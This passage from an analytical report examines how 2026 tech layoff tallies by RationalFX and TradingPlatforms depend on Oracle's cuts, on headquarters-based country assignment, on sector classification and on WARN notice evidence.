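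The share of layoffs linked to AI depends much more on the Oracle figure. RationalFX attributed 37,638 layoffs to AI, and 67% of them were at Oracle, because RationalFX put all 25,254 of Oracle's cuts in that category. In February it had found only 1,430 AI-related layoffs worldwide, and Oracle's cuts account for about 70% of the increase since then.

Changing the size of the Oracle cuts moves the AI share by only a few percentage points, as the table shows. Whether the cuts are classified as AI-related matters far more. Keeping them in the world total but not counting them as AI-related reduces the share from 48% to 16%, and leaving Oracle out altogether reduces it to 23%. The widely repeated finding that almost half of the quarter's tech layoffs were due to AI therefore depends mostly on a judgment about Oracle's motives.

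RationalFX acknowledged part of this in the release carried by IT Edge News' *Oracle and Amazon's AI spending spree coincides with 80,000 global tech layoffs* (2026). It noted that Oracle heavily skewed the AI figure, and it defined the category broadly, as jobs lost "directly or indirectly" to AI and automation.

### Were the cuts "entirely AI-driven"?

RationalFX described Oracle's cuts as "entirely AI-driven". The phrase could mean that AI systems had taken over the work, making the jobs unnecessary, or that Oracle was cutting staff to pay for AI data centres, in which case it may still need the work done.

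RationalFX seems to have meant mainly the second, since it wrote of Oracle moving resources into automation and AI infrastructure. TradingPlatforms said more explicitly that AI had not directly replaced Oracle's workers at scale, but later in the same text it described automation as replacing many administrative, support and technical functions. It gave no numbers for either explanation.

There is good evidence that Oracle needed money. TD Cowen estimated that its data-centre plans would require $156 billion in capital spending, and the company was raising $45 billion to $50 billion in debt and equity in 2026. The Next Web reported that several American banks were charging more for loans or had withdrawn from some of its projects. Oracle was profitable, with net income of $6.13 billion in the second quarter of its financial year, up 95%, but it could still run short of cash if it built faster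 than its income allowed.

Even so, TD Cowen's estimated savings of $8 billion to $10 billion from layoffs amount to only about 5% or 6% of the $156 billion. *What Oracle's Layoffs Really Signal For B2B Marketing, Sales, And Revenue Operations*, an analysis by the research and advisory firm Forrester, argued that the economics had changed and that companies were removing roles that no longer fitted how they wanted to operate. It rejected the idea that Oracle was cutting jobs "because AI suddenly works".

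In the business risks section of its annual report, Oracle gave more causes for its workforce adjustments: changes in management, products and strategy; performance issues; acquisitions; and other internal and external considerations. It added that its adoption of AI technologies had resulted, and might continue to result, in "reductions to our workforce".

That statement to investors is the best evidence that AI directly replaced workers at Oracle, because it concerns AI that the company uses in its own operations, not the data centres it builds for customers. It also fits Bloomberg's report that some of the planned cuts targeted roles the company expected AI to make unnecessary.

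Oracle didn't say how many jobs AI affected, and it listed AI alongside other causes. Companies also write risk sections to warn investors about a wide range of risks, so the order and wording are a weak guide to how much each cause mattered in March. Some of the 25,254 layoffs probably happened because AI took over work that people had done, and many more because of the cost of building data centres. Oracle hasn't disclosed anything that supports the word "entirely".

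## Which countries do the figures name, and where did the workers live?

RationalFX assigned 59,510 of the quarter's 78,557 layoffs, or 76%, to the United States. That total includes everyone American companies laid off worldwide, many of whom lived in other countries. Oracle's annual reports suggest that more than half of its cuts were abroad. Subtracting only those cuts from the American total lowers the US share to about 57%.

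The table gives the country figures from the April release, which IT Edge News carried. The percentages are calculated from those figures, so the American share is 75.8% rather than the published 76.7%.

| Country of headquarters | Layoffs | Share of total | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59,510 | 75.8% | 54, led by Oracle, Amazon and Block |
| Australia | 4,450 | 5.7% | WiseTech Global (2,000), Atlassian (1,600), Telstra (650), Envato (200) |
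| Austria | 2,000 | 2.5% | ams OSRAM |
| Sweden | 1,938 | 2.5% | Ericsson (1,900) and others |
| Netherlands | 1,700 | 2.2% | ASML |
| India | 1,620 | 2.1% | 6, including Flipkart, Ola Electric and HGS |
| Israel | 1,539 | 2.0% | 7, in cybersecurity, gaming and AI |
| Singapore | 1,196 | 1.5% | 3, including Livspace and Crypto.com |
| United Kingdom | 1,050 | 1.3% | none named |
| Spain | 750 | 1.0% | none named |
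| France | 259 | 0.3% | none named |
| Czech Republic | 250 | 0.3% | none named |
| Germany | 200 | 0.3% | none named |
| China | 150 | 0.2% | none named |
| Japan | 70 | 0.1% | none named |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | under 0.1% | none named |
| Countries the release doesn't name | 1,870 | 2.4% | none named |

The last row is what remains of the total after subtracting the 16 named countries. It is larger than India's figure, so the ranking from sixth place down may be missing a country. The February edition also listed Argentina and the British Virgin Islands, which probably account for a small part of the remainder.

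Outside the United States, most of the countries that rank high in the table do so because of one or two companies. Austria and the Netherlands have one company each, and Ericsson accounts for 98% of Sweden's total. Australia ranks second because of four companies, two of which made 81% of its cuts. RationalFX singled out Australia as the only country where every layoff was tied to AI, but that finding covers only four employers and is little evidence about Australian tech jobs in general.

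### The headquarters rule

The February edition that African Eye Report published sets out the *headquarters rule*, which counts all of a company's layoffs under the country where it has its headquarters. An Oracle programmer laid off in Bengaluru would be counted under the United States, and a WiseTech support worker laid off in Chicago under Australia.

The rule is practical because companies usually announce a worldwide number and don't say how many of the jobs are in each country. A compiler who sorted layoffs by place of work would have to leave most of them out or guess. The rule also avoids counting anyone twice, and it accurately shows how many people each country's tech companies are laying off.

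The country figures can be misleading if read as a map of where jobs were lost. In February, RationalFX counted 60 layoffs at the blockchain platform Polygon under the British Virgin Islands, which put the islands among the ten most affected countries. It seems unlikely that many of the workers lived there.

RationalFX has not always made clear that its country totals include job cuts abroad. Electronics Media's *The Tech Industry's Workforce Crisis* (2025), a version of an earlier RationalFX report, explained that American companies were cutting staff "not just in the United States but in their offshore offices and manufacturing plants". According to the Network World article quoted by Slashdot, the American total for 2025 also covered domestic and offshore operations. But in the February 2026 edition RationalFX wrote that 24,600 job cuts were "occurring in the United States", and the April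 release has no reminder that the figures are worldwide.

Many journalists therefore read the table as showing where the lost jobs were located. Tom's Hardware wrote that more than 76% of the affected positions were "located in the U.S.", and TweakTown and TechSpot (2026) both reported that the cuts had occurred there. RationalFX's own wording in February makes this an easy mistake, but its method doesn't support reading the table that way.

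City figures are misread in the same way. RationalFX put Seattle first in its February list of cities, with 16,590 employees "affected worldwide", because Amazon has its headquarters there. Dayanand (2026), in *Tech layoffs top 30,000 in 2026. Worst hit countries revealed*, concluded from this list that established technology centres were "absorbing the largest employment shocks". Amazon's legal notice for Washington state covers nearly 2,200 workers, according to Dailyfly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs*. More than 1,400 of them worked in Seattle and more than 600 in neighbouring Bellevue. Only about 9% of the 16,000 Amazon layoffs that RationalFX listed under Seattle were therefore in the city.

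HR Dive compared TradingPlatforms' late-June figures, 121,072 layoffs for the United States and 2,577 for India, with the two countries' populations and found the layoffs disproportionate. But that comparison needs figures for where the laid-off workers lived, and TradingPlatforms also seems to count layoffs by the company's home country. It counts 25,254 Oracle positions "worldwide", according to IT Edge News' *Cloud and SaaS companies account for 28,000 of April's 80,000 tech layoffs* (2026), and could not reach its American total without nearly all of them. The number of tech workers in each country would also be a better basis for comparison than total population.

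### How many of Oracle's cuts were abroad?

Oracle matters most here because it has the largest entry in the count. It hasn't published a breakdown of the March layoffs by country, but it reports its staff numbers in the United States and abroad once a year, so the change between two reports gives a rough idea of where the cuts fell.

On 31 May 2025, Oracle had about 58,000 full-time employees in the United States and 104,000 in other countries. A year later it had about 49,000 and 92,000, according to its next annual report. The American staff had shrunk by 9,000, or 16%, and the foreign staff by 12,000, or 12%. Oracle employs many more people abroad, so 57% of the net loss was there despite the smaller percentage decline.

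If the layoffs in RationalFX's count had the same split, about 14,400 of the 25,254 were abroad and 10,800 in the United States. Subtracting 14,400 from the American total leaves about 45,100 layoffs, which is 57% of the worldwide 78,557. (It is a coincidence that this percentage matches the foreign share of Oracle's losses.)

The next table shows how the result changes with other assumptions about Oracle. Every other company stays where RationalFX put it.

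| Assumption about Oracle's 25,254 layoffs | Oracle layoffs abroad | US total, all companies | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the United States | 0 | 59,510 | 75.8% |
| 12,000 in India and the rest in the United States | 12,000 | 47,510 | 60.5% |
| Same split as the year's net loss of staff | 14,400 | 45,100 | 57.4% |
| Same split as Oracle's staff in May 2025 | 16,200 | 43,300 | 55.1% |

The 57% estimate assumes, among other things, that Oracle's total is right. That total is doubtful, but it has little effect on the estimate. With the same split, the US share would be 58% if Oracle had 20,000 layoffs and 57% if it had 30,000.

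A more important assumption is that the March layoffs were split between the United States and other countries in the same way as the net change in headcount over twelve months. If Oracle hired more people abroad than at home during the year, it must have laid off more people abroad than the headcount suggests, and the true US share would be lower. If it hired mostly in the United States, the true US share would be higher.

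The headcounts have two smaller problems. Oracle rounds them to the nearest thousand, so the foreign part of the loss could be between about 52% and 62%, which would put the US share between 56% and 59%. The US headcount for May 2026 may also include the 1,193 workers in California and Washington who were still serving their notice. Adding them to the US losses would raise the US share to 58%.

None of these corrections brings the share close to 76%. That figure would correctly measure where people worked only if foreign companies had laid off as many people in the United States as American companies laid off abroad. RationalFX counts 19,047 layoffs by companies based outside the United States, so about three quarters of those would have had to be in the United States just to offset Oracle's layoffs abroad.

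WARN notices don't confirm the estimate that Oracle laid off 10,800 people in the United States. Notices from three states cover 1,732 workers, about a sixth of that number. Notices in other states could explain part of the difference, as could layoffs at small sites, which can be too small to legally require a notice. Oracle may also have laid off fewer than 10,800 people in the United States, with resignations accounting for more of the decline in its staff there.

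### Did Oracle cut 12,000 jobs in India?

Indian news outlets widely reported that Oracle had laid off about 12,000 people in India, while RationalFX's total for the country is 1,620. The two numbers can both be right, because RationalFX counts layoffs by the location of a company's headquarters and so would count Oracle's Indian staff under the United States. Its total for India could therefore be far below the number of people laid off there.

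The figure of 12,000 Oracle layoffs in India is weakly supported. The American Bazaar (2026) traces it to the news agency PTI, which quoted two people who had lost their jobs, one of them from Oracle's human resources team. That person may have seen a list for India or may have been repeating what colleagues said. The News Minute's *Oracle layoffs affect 12,000 in India as company shifts to AI* attributed the number to "multiple reports" and noted that it was unconfirmed. Business Today (2026), an Indian business magazine, included it in a worldwide total of 30,000 without saying it was unconfirmed.

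In August, People Matters' *India may have absorbed over half of Oracle's 21,000 job cuts* (2026) still described the number of layoffs in India as an estimate that Oracle had not confirmed. The headline may overstate India's share because it compares those layoffs with Oracle's net loss of 21,000 staff rather than its total layoffs.

The evidence that Oracle made large cuts in India is stronger than the evidence for the exact number. Employees there described receiving the emails early on 31 March, and The American Bazaar reported severance terms of 15 days' salary for each year of service, a month's notice pay, and two more months' salary for those who agreed to resign voluntarily. But such terms would apply to a group of any size, so they don't confirm the number.

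The figure of 12,000 layoffs in India looks rather high against Oracle's annual report, which shows that its staff in all foreign countries fell by 12,000 during the year. If India alone had 12,000 layoffs, hiring must have made up for every other departure outside the United States, including the people laid off in Canada and Mexico on the same day. That is possible, but India would then account for 83% of the 14,400 foreign layoffs estimated above, leaving only 2,400 for all other countries.

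Adding the 12,000 reported Oracle layoffs would bring India's total to 13,620, or 17% of the quarter's layoffs, three times Australia's share. Even 2,831 Oracle layoffs, less than a quarter of the reported number, would be enough to move India into second place. Oracle probably laid off at least that many people there, although nobody outside the company can show it.

### Australia, Austria and the other smaller totals

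The headquarters rule also assigns layoffs to smaller countries where employers have their head offices, even though the people worked elsewhere. These companies have published more about their cuts than Oracle has.

RationalFX put all 1,600 of Atlassian's layoffs under Australia, the company's home country. But a spokesperson told LeadDev that 40% of the affected roles were in North America, 30% in Australia and 16% in India (*Atlassian cuts 1,600 jobs as AI reshapes tech skills*, 2026). The Next Web converted these percentages into about 640, 480 and 250 people, with the rest in Japan, the Philippines, Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

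**WiseTech Global.** An even smaller share of WiseTech's 2,000 job cuts was probably in Australia. The cuts extended to its American subsidiary e2open, and Reuters' *WiseTech to axe a third of global workforce in two‑year AI pivot* (2026) put the company's staff at around 7,000 people in 40 countries. Three months after the announcement, almost 200 employees based in Australia were due to lose their jobs, according to Information Age's *Sacked WiseTech staff banned from four rival firms*.

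More Australian cuts may have followed, but most of the 2,000 must have been elsewhere, because WiseTech had too few staff in Australia. Professionals Australia, the union for tech workers, said in *‘People are terrified’* that more than 590 employees had signed a petition and that they were over half of WiseTech's technical staff in Australia, which means there were fewer than about 1,180. WiseTech planned to cut its product development and customer service teams by up to half, so it would lose at most about 590 technical staff in Australia, plus some people in customer service and other departments.

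If WiseTech cut between 200 and 600 jobs in Australia, and the telecoms company Telstra and the online marketplace Envato made all their cuts there, the country's total would fall from 4,450 to between 1,500 and 1,900. Australia would then lose second place even if the table included none of Oracle's layoffs in India.

Austria ranks third almost entirely because ams OSRAM has its head office in Premstätten. About half of the company's 2,000 job cuts are in Asia, according to Eurofound. Within Europe, Germany will lose the most jobs, according to the news agency dpa-AFX, quoted in Evertiq's *ams Osram to cut 2000 jobs under new savings programme* (2026). The semiconductor plant in Regensburg alone stands to lose a few hundred. These accounts give no figure for Austria, but its losses are probably in the hundreds at most. RationalFX's table lists only 200 job cuts for all of Germany, fewer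 than the 270 jobs at the lamp factory that ams OSRAM is closing in Schwabmünchen.

**Ericsson and ASML.** The Swedish and Dutch totals match where people work much more closely. Ericsson proposed to cut 1,600 positions in Sweden, which is 84% of its entry. ASML planned 1,400 cuts in the Netherlands and 300 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML workers still in the dark seven weeks after 1,700 management cuts*. Eurofound's figure of 1,500 for the Netherlands would leave 200 for the United States.

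Livspace, a home-design platform, laid off about 1,000 people, or 12% of its staff, but sources disagree on where it is based. RationalFX counted the layoffs under Singapore, and The Manila Times' *Tech layoffs top 45,000 in early 2026* (2026), which summarised the March edition, called the company Singapore-based. Business Today calls it Bengaluru-based. Both may be correct, because a company can have its legal seat in one country and its main offices in another.

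Livspace accounts for about 84% of Singapore's total, and without it only 196 layoffs remain. Counting its 1,000 layoffs under India instead would raise India's total from 1,620 to 2,620, and adding Atlassian's 250 cuts there would bring it to about 2,870. None of the sources gives the number of laid-off Livspace workers who lived in India, but if the company's main office is in Bengaluru, most of them probably did.

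These six companies account for 10,200 of the 19,047 layoffs outside the US total. Probably fewer than half of the 10,200 were in the country that RationalFX named. Correcting the locations changes the US share only slightly. The published splits for Atlassian and ASML move about 940 layoffs into the United States (slightly fewer if Atlassian's North American cuts included Canada), which, with the Oracle correction, brings the US share to 59%. Layoffs at e2open would add an unknown number.

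### What WARN notices add

Because WARN notices name the site of each layoff, they give the clearest evidence of cuts in the United States. They miss smaller layoffs, so their totals are only a rough minimum for each company's US cuts.

Amazon has not published a breakdown of its 16,000 cuts by country, but Market Realist's *Amazon is cutting 16,000 jobs worldwide* (2026) reported that most were in the United States. It also described an internal email, sent by mistake before the announcement, that mentioned affected staff in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica.

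LayoffTracker's *Amazon layoffs in 2026* (2026), a page compiled from state records, shows 16,004 affected workers in seven states. That total matches the size of Amazon's new round only by coincidence, so it doesn't confirm that the whole round was American. The page appears to sort notices by the date the job losses took effect, and it includes entries for 26 January, two days before Amazon announced the new round. Those entries belong to the October 2025 layoffs, for which the usual 90 days ended around then.

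The January layoffs took effect from late April to late June, according to Dailyfly. LayoffTracker lists 9,251 workers for April, its highest monthly figure. If all of them were part of the January round, at least 58% of the 16,000 cuts were in the United States, and up to 6,749 were abroad or at American sites that the April notices don't cover. The April figure could be too low, because some notices took effect in May and June, or too high, if it includes unrelated closures.

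Subtracting the full 6,749 from the American total, after the corrections for Oracle, Atlassian and ASML, would leave about 39,300 layoffs, or 50% of the worldwide count. This probably undercounts Amazon's American layoffs, because it treats every job without an April notice as foreign. Leaving Amazon's entry unchanged gives 59%, which is probably too high. The actual American share may well lie between the two, but the figures for the 52 other American companies, with 18,256 layoffs, are uncorrected, and many of those companies also have staff abroad.

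WARN notices also show a different distribution of layoffs across the American states. RationalFX said in February that Washington had overtaken California as the centre of the layoffs, because Amazon is based there. In LayoffTracker's data, which covers both rounds of Amazon layoffs, California has more affected Amazon workers than any other state, with 7,020. Washington's notices include 491 workers at Oracle, which is based in Texas, and 63 at Atlassian. The Oracle notice covers remote workers as well as staff in the Seattle offices, according to The American Bazaar, and most of the 63 at Atlassian worked remotely, according to The Next Web. Even a notice tied to a site may not show where remote staff live.

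### How one company moved the US share

RationalFX put the American share of layoffs at 80% in early February, 68% in March and 76% on 1 April. The table shows the three editions. Its last column excludes Amazon from all three and Oracle from the April edition, the first to list Oracle's cuts among the largest.

| Edition | World total | US companies | US layoffs | US share | US share without Amazon and Oracle |
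|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 30,700 | 38 | 24,600 | 80% | 59% |
| 9 March | 45,363 | 43 | 30,846 | 68% | 51% |
| 1 April | 78,557 | 54 | 59,510 | 76% | 49% |

Amazon's cuts kept the American share high in February. Over the next month, total layoffs for all other countries more than doubled, from 6,100 to 14,517. WiseTech, Livspace and ams OSRAM accounted for 5,000 of that increase. American companies added 6,246 layoffs in the same period, nearly half of them from the larger figure for Block.

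Oracle's 25,254 layoffs then reversed the trend, making up 88% of the increase in the US total between the March and April editions. Without them, the US share would have fallen again, to 64%. Oracle sent its emails on 31 March, so a count that ended a day earlier would have shown a US share well below the one Nikkei reported.

In the last column, the share falls from 59% to 49%. Excluding Amazon and Oracle, companies based outside the United States made slightly more than half of the quarter's remaining layoffs. The rise from 68% to 76% also depends on counting Oracle's layoffs abroad as American. If RationalFX had added only Oracle's estimated 10,800 US layoffs to the American total, and the other 14,400 to the countries where those people worked, the US share would have dropped from 68% in March to 57% in April.

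## Which parts of the tech industry were cut?

Cloud and SaaS companies made 35% of the layoffs in the TradingPlatforms count, and e-commerce companies made another 23%. Most of those cuts were at Oracle and Amazon. Excluding the largest company in each of the ten categories TradingPlatforms published reduces their total from 68,486 layoffs to about 12,000 and makes the differences between categories much smaller.

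The figures in the table come from the April release in IT Edge News. The percentages are calculations from TradingPlatforms' own total of 80,117.

| Category | Layoffs | Share of total | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and SaaS | 28,390 | 35.4% | 6 |
| E-commerce and marketplaces | 18,769 | 23.4% | 6 |
| Blockchain and crypto | 4,499 | 5.6% | 9 |
| Hardware and electronics | 4,213 | 5.3% | 7 |
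| Telecommunications | 2,943 | 3.7% | 3 |
| Social media | 2,897 | 3.6% | 3 |
| Logistics and supply chain | 2,000 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Healthcare technology | 1,641 | 2.0% | 3 |
| Video games | 1,614 | 2.0% | 8 |
| Electric vehicles | 1,520 | 1.9% | 3 |
| Categories the release doesn't name | 11,631 | 14.5% | not given |

TradingPlatforms presents these ten as the sectors with the most layoffs, so every category it left out must have had fewer than electric vehicles. The remaining 11,631 layoffs must therefore be spread across at least eight more categories. The table covers 49 companies worldwide, but TradingPlatforms counted 62 in the United States alone, so at least 13 American companies are missing from it. The actual number is probably much higher, because the 49 include foreign companies such as Ericsson and ASML.

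The text printed in the Oman Observer calls cloud and SaaS the "hardest-hit" sectors. They had the most layoffs, but the table doesn't adjust for how many people each sector employs. The crypto exchange Gemini cut roughly 30% of its staff but added little to its category's total, while Oracle cut many more jobs but a smaller share of its workforce.

### The same table without the largest companies

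The next table removes the largest company from each category.

| Category | Largest company | Its layoffs | Its share of the category | Layoffs at the others | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and SaaS | Oracle | 25,254 | 89% | 3,136 | 5 |
| E-commerce and marketplaces | Amazon | 16,000 | 85% | 2,769 | 5 |
| Hardware and electronics | ams OSRAM | 2,000 | 47% | 2,213 | 6 |
| Telecommunications | Ericsson | 1,900 | 65% | 1,043 | 2 |
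| Electric vehicles | not named | at least 507 | at least 33% | at most 1,013 | 2 |
| Social media | Meta | 2,200 | 76% | 697 | 2 |
| Video games | Epic Games | over 1,000 | at least 62% | at most 614 | 7 |
| Blockchain and crypto | Block | 4,000 | 89% | 499 | 8 |
| Healthcare technology | CoverMyMeds | 1,500 | 91% | 141 | 2 |
| Logistics and supply chain | WiseTech Global | 2,000 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

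Some of these entries are inferred. The one logistics company isn't named in the release, but WiseTech, which makes logistics software and had 2,000 layoffs, is the only company known to fit. Meta's 2,200 is RationalFX's figure, and adding the 677 layoffs at Pinterest and about 20 at X matches the social media total. The three electric vehicle companies aren't named either, but the largest must have made at least a third of the cuts in that sector.

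Cloud and e-commerce still come first and second, but they are now only 367 layoffs apart. Blockchain and crypto drops from third place to eighth. The nine named companies made 82% of the layoffs in the ten categories. The remaining 12,100 or so are only slightly more than the 11,631 that TradingPlatforms left uncategorised. To find cuts spread across many employers, a reader would therefore need the part of the list that the release omits.

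If the count had closed on 30 March, the day before Oracle sent its layoff emails, cloud and SaaS would have ranked fourth with about 3,100 layoffs, behind e-commerce, crypto and hardware. Oracle's figure is an estimate, but even if the true number were 20,000, Oracle would still account for 86% of the category's layoffs.

Atlassian, Salesforce and Workday made 3,000 of the other 3,136 cloud cuts, and two more companies made the remaining 136. According to African Eye Report's *Tech Sector Layoffs Nearing 100K in the first 4 Months* (2026), Salesforce's roughly 1,000 cuts were in customer support and sales-related teams, and Workday's 400 were mainly in corporate and operations jobs. So even in this category, many of the jobs that software companies cut were not programming jobs.

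The e-commerce cuts outside Amazon look more like separate decisions by individual companies than signs of a slump in online shopping. The online grocer Ocado cut 1,000 jobs in Britain as it automated warehouses, while eBay cut about 800, or 6% of its staff, after agreeing to buy the second-hand clothing app Depop for $1.2 billion. Business Today reported that the Indian retailer Flipkart had asked around 300 people to leave after annual performance reviews. Later in April, TradingPlatforms put the figure at 500.

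ams OSRAM and ASML made 88% of the cuts in hardware. The other 513 layoffs were at five other companies, including 220 at the chip-testing company FormFactor and 134 at the storage maker Western Digital.

TradingPlatforms must have left out the 11,000 cuts that Quinn reported at Dell, because they are more than twice its hardware total. Including them would have raised hardware to 15,213 layoffs and third place, but most of Dell's decline came before 2026, so the smaller total is better for this quarter.

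Crypto and video games, the categories with the most companies, had relatively few layoffs. Apart from Block, eight crypto companies cut an average of about 62 jobs each. TradingPlatforms attributed the crypto cuts to market pressure and a shift towards automation. Soon afterwards, another crypto company, StarkWare, cut roughly 70 jobs following a sharp fall in revenue.

In video games, the seven companies other than Epic cut fewer than 90 jobs each on average. Epic blamed falling engagement with its game *Fortnite*, while Ubisoft was cancelling projects and reorganising studios. The Oman Observer also names Tencent, Riot Games, Crystal Dynamics and Embracer. Tencent owns Riot, so the eight companies are not all independent. Of the sectors in the table, games still show the strongest evidence of a shared problem, because several studios were cutting staff as projects failed or players lost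 interest. That evidence is limited because the table doesn't show how many studios made no cuts.

Alan Cohen, an analyst at RationalFX, argued in the release carried by IT Edge News that when companies in telecoms, semiconductors, fintech and logistics software all cite AI as the driver of their layoffs, it suggests "something more structural than a sectoral correction".

The argument rests on only a handful of companies across Cohen's four industries. Fintech here means mainly Block, and logistics software means WiseTech. In telecoms, Telstra linked its 650 cuts to AI, but Ericsson made the largest cuts, almost three times as many, and gave other reasons. ASML and ams OSRAM, which made the largest cuts in semiconductors, also gave other reasons.

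### One category for each company

TradingPlatforms assigns each company to one category. Like assigning layoffs to the country where a company has its headquarters, this is practical because it doesn't require a breakdown of the cuts, and companies seldom publish how many jobs they cut in each line of business. But a large company can cut jobs in several industries at once, and this method counts them all under one.

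Amazon is the most important case because its cuts also reached the cloud and advertising divisions, according to Business Today. Amazon hasn't published a breakdown by division. If half of the cuts had been in the cloud business, the cloud category would rise to 36,390 layoffs, or 45% of the total, and e-commerce would fall to 10,769, or 13%. E-commerce would lose second place only if about 14,300 of Amazon's 16,000 layoffs were moved to other categories. The order of the top two categories is therefore fairly reliable, though their percentages remain uncertain.

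Meta's 2,200 layoffs are similarly all counted under social media, though about 1,500 of them were at Reality Labs, its headset division. Moving those cuts to hardware would reduce social media to 1,397 layoffs and raise hardware to 5,713, enough to overtake crypto for third place.

Block should probably not be in the crypto category. It has bitcoin products but is mainly a payments business. RationalFX called it a "fintech and payments provider" in the February release that African Eye Report published, and Business Today calls it a fintech firm. Without Block, blockchain and crypto has only 499 layoffs and drops out of the ten largest categories. Block accounts for 89% of the category's layoffs, and its chief executive attributed them to AI, so crypto's third place is weak evidence that falling coin prices led to the cuts.

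WiseTech raises the opposite problem, because it could reasonably be in a larger category. The Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026) describes it as a logistics software company. It is classed here by its customers, which makes it the only company in the logistics category. Classing it by its product would eliminate that category and bring the cloud and SaaS total to 30,390.

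Cloud companies are harder to separate from other software companies. Autodesk, which makes design software for engineers and architects, had cut about 1,000 jobs by March. An article on longform.social, based on RationalFX's data, described both Autodesk and Salesforce as enterprise software providers, which sell software to large organisations. But TradingPlatforms listed Salesforce under cloud and SaaS in April, and Autodesk under enterprise software in its August edition.

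Autodesk can't have been in the cloud category in April either. Oracle, Atlassian, Salesforce and Workday account for 28,254 of that category's 28,390 layoffs, which leaves only 136, far fewer than Autodesk's 1,000. Its cuts were most likely among the 11,631 outside the ten named categories.

The label "cloud and software", often attached to the 28,000 figure, is therefore too broad. TradingPlatforms itself used a looser label in the Oman Observer, "cloud, computing, and SaaS companies". In April, adding enterprise software would have increased the cloud total by at most about 5%, because it wasn't among the ten largest categories and so had no more than 1,520 layoffs.

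Other compilers defined the categories differently and got different rankings. A mid-March table by Index.dev (2026), a recruitment company for software developers, lists 17,003 layoffs in "Software & Tech" and 2,722 in e-commerce and retail. Amazon's 16,000 cuts exceed the e-commerce and retail figure, so Index.dev must have classed Amazon as a software company or left it out. If TradingPlatforms had moved all of Amazon's cuts to cloud and SaaS, that category would have had 55% of the total and e-commerce would have fallen to sixth place.

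Index.dev also lists 1,100 layoffs in a separate category for payment and point-of-sale systems. That equals RationalFX's first figure for Block, which was already out of date by then.

Angel One's *Global Tech Layoffs Crosses 93,000 So Far in 2026 Amid AI-Driven Restructuring* (2026) ranks consumer technology first, with 14,705 layoffs at 23 companies, including Meta, Epic Games and Pinterest. Finance is second, with 5,097 at 17 companies. Amazon alone cut more jobs than either total, so the ranking must leave out Amazon and Oracle or put them in a category it doesn't rank. The consumer category includes more companies than any category in the TradingPlatforms table, partly because it combines social media, games and other consumer businesses.

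### Did the ranking last?

In TradingPlatforms' later editions, cloud and SaaS remained first and e-commerce second, but the sector in third place changed at least twice. Social media was sixth in early April. Snap then cut 1,000 jobs, and Meta announced about 8,000 more cuts on 23 April. These brought the social media total to around 12,100, according to African Eye Report, and moved the sector well past crypto and hardware.

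HR Dive reported that cloud and e-commerce still led in the 26 June edition. By August, IT services had taken third place, according to IT Edge News' *Enterprise tech layoffs hit 13000 in 2026 as ServiceNow cuts deep* (2026). The table combines that edition's five largest sectors with company figures from the July and August editions.

| Category | Layoffs by August | Largest company | Its share of the category | Layoffs at the others |
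|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and SaaS | 37,492 | Oracle (25,254) | 67% | 12,238 |
| E-commerce and marketplaces | 22,633 | Amazon (17,094) | 76% | 5,539 |
| IT services | 16,756 | Cognizant (15,000) | 90% | 1,756 |
| Social media | 13,592 | Meta (10,400) | 77% | 3,192 |
| Enterprise software | 13,308 | Cisco (4,000) | 30% | 9,308 |

The top two categories' share of all layoffs fell from 59% in early April to 37% by August, as large cuts elsewhere caught up with those at Oracle and Amazon.

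IT services probably ranks where it does because of one announcement. *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring* (Dayanand, 2026) reported that Cognizant was cutting up to 15,000 jobs, most of them expected to be in India, and TradingPlatforms counted all 15,000. The August release doesn't state Cognizant's category, but only IT services and the two larger categories are big enough to include 15,000 layoffs, and Cognizant is an IT services company.

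Some of the later additions had little to do with technology jobs. Amazon's total rose partly because the company filed a notice for about 600 workers at a warehouse in Homestead, Florida, which it was converting into a different type of logistics centre. Dayanand reported that around 1,000 jobs were expected to return when the site reopened in 2028.

The cloud total grew by 9,102 between early April and August, and hardly any of the increase came from Oracle, which suggests that layoffs in the sector had become less concentrated. The July edition added 500 to Oracle's figure after cuts in Romania, although IANS still gave it as 25,254 in August.

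But Microsoft could account for much of that growth. Its reported cuts of about 5,500 jobs, a number it hasn't confirmed, were in sales, consulting and the Xbox games business. If TradingPlatforms counted all of them, including any games jobs, under cloud and SaaS, they make up 60% of the category's increase.

The count for enterprise software changed most, from at most 1,520 layoffs in early April to 13,308 by August. It is the only one of the five largest categories in which no company made more than a third of the cuts. Cisco cut 4,000 jobs, Amdocs, which serves mainly telecoms companies, cut 2,900, and Autodesk cut 1,000. ServiceNow planned to cut up to 1,000. Companies in Israel, Canada, the Netherlands and Germany made smaller cuts, including about 600 at Monday.com and 400 at OpenText.

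Cisco is best known for network equipment and could just as well be counted under hardware, but enterprise software would still have 9,308 layoffs without it. By August, adding enterprise software to cloud and SaaS would have raised the total by 35%, to 50,800, so the loose phrase "cloud and software" had become seriously misleading, though it had made little difference in April.

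## How does the quarter compare with the same quarter of 2024 and 2025?

Technology companies announced more layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2024 or 2025. The total on the tracker Layoffs.fyi, as it stood in April 2026, was 136% higher than in 2025 and 23% higher than in 2024. A separate count covering only US-based employers was 40% higher than in 2025 and 23% higher than in 2024. Both counts were far below their levels of early 2023.

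The rise since 2024 depends on Oracle's layoffs. Without the largest layoff in each quarter, the Layoffs.fyi first-quarter total for 2026 is probably about 15% lower than the total for 2024, though still about 54% higher than the total for 2025.

### Why the comparison has to stay within one list

Comparing one tracker's 2026 figure with another's 2025 figure can show a false rise or hide a real one, because trackers cover very different sets of companies. For all of 2025, RationalFX counted 244,851 layoffs (Mzekandaba, *2025 global tech sector layoffs surpass 200k*, 2026), while Layoffs.fyi counted 122,606, about half as many (Free Press Journal, *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll*, 2026).

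Layoffs.fyi's figures show a 136% rise in tech layoffs from early 2025 to early 2026. The rise is 163% if RationalFX's count of 78,557 for 2026 is compared with Layoffs.fyi's 29,845 for 2025, and 230% if Voronoi's 98,623 is used for 2026 instead.

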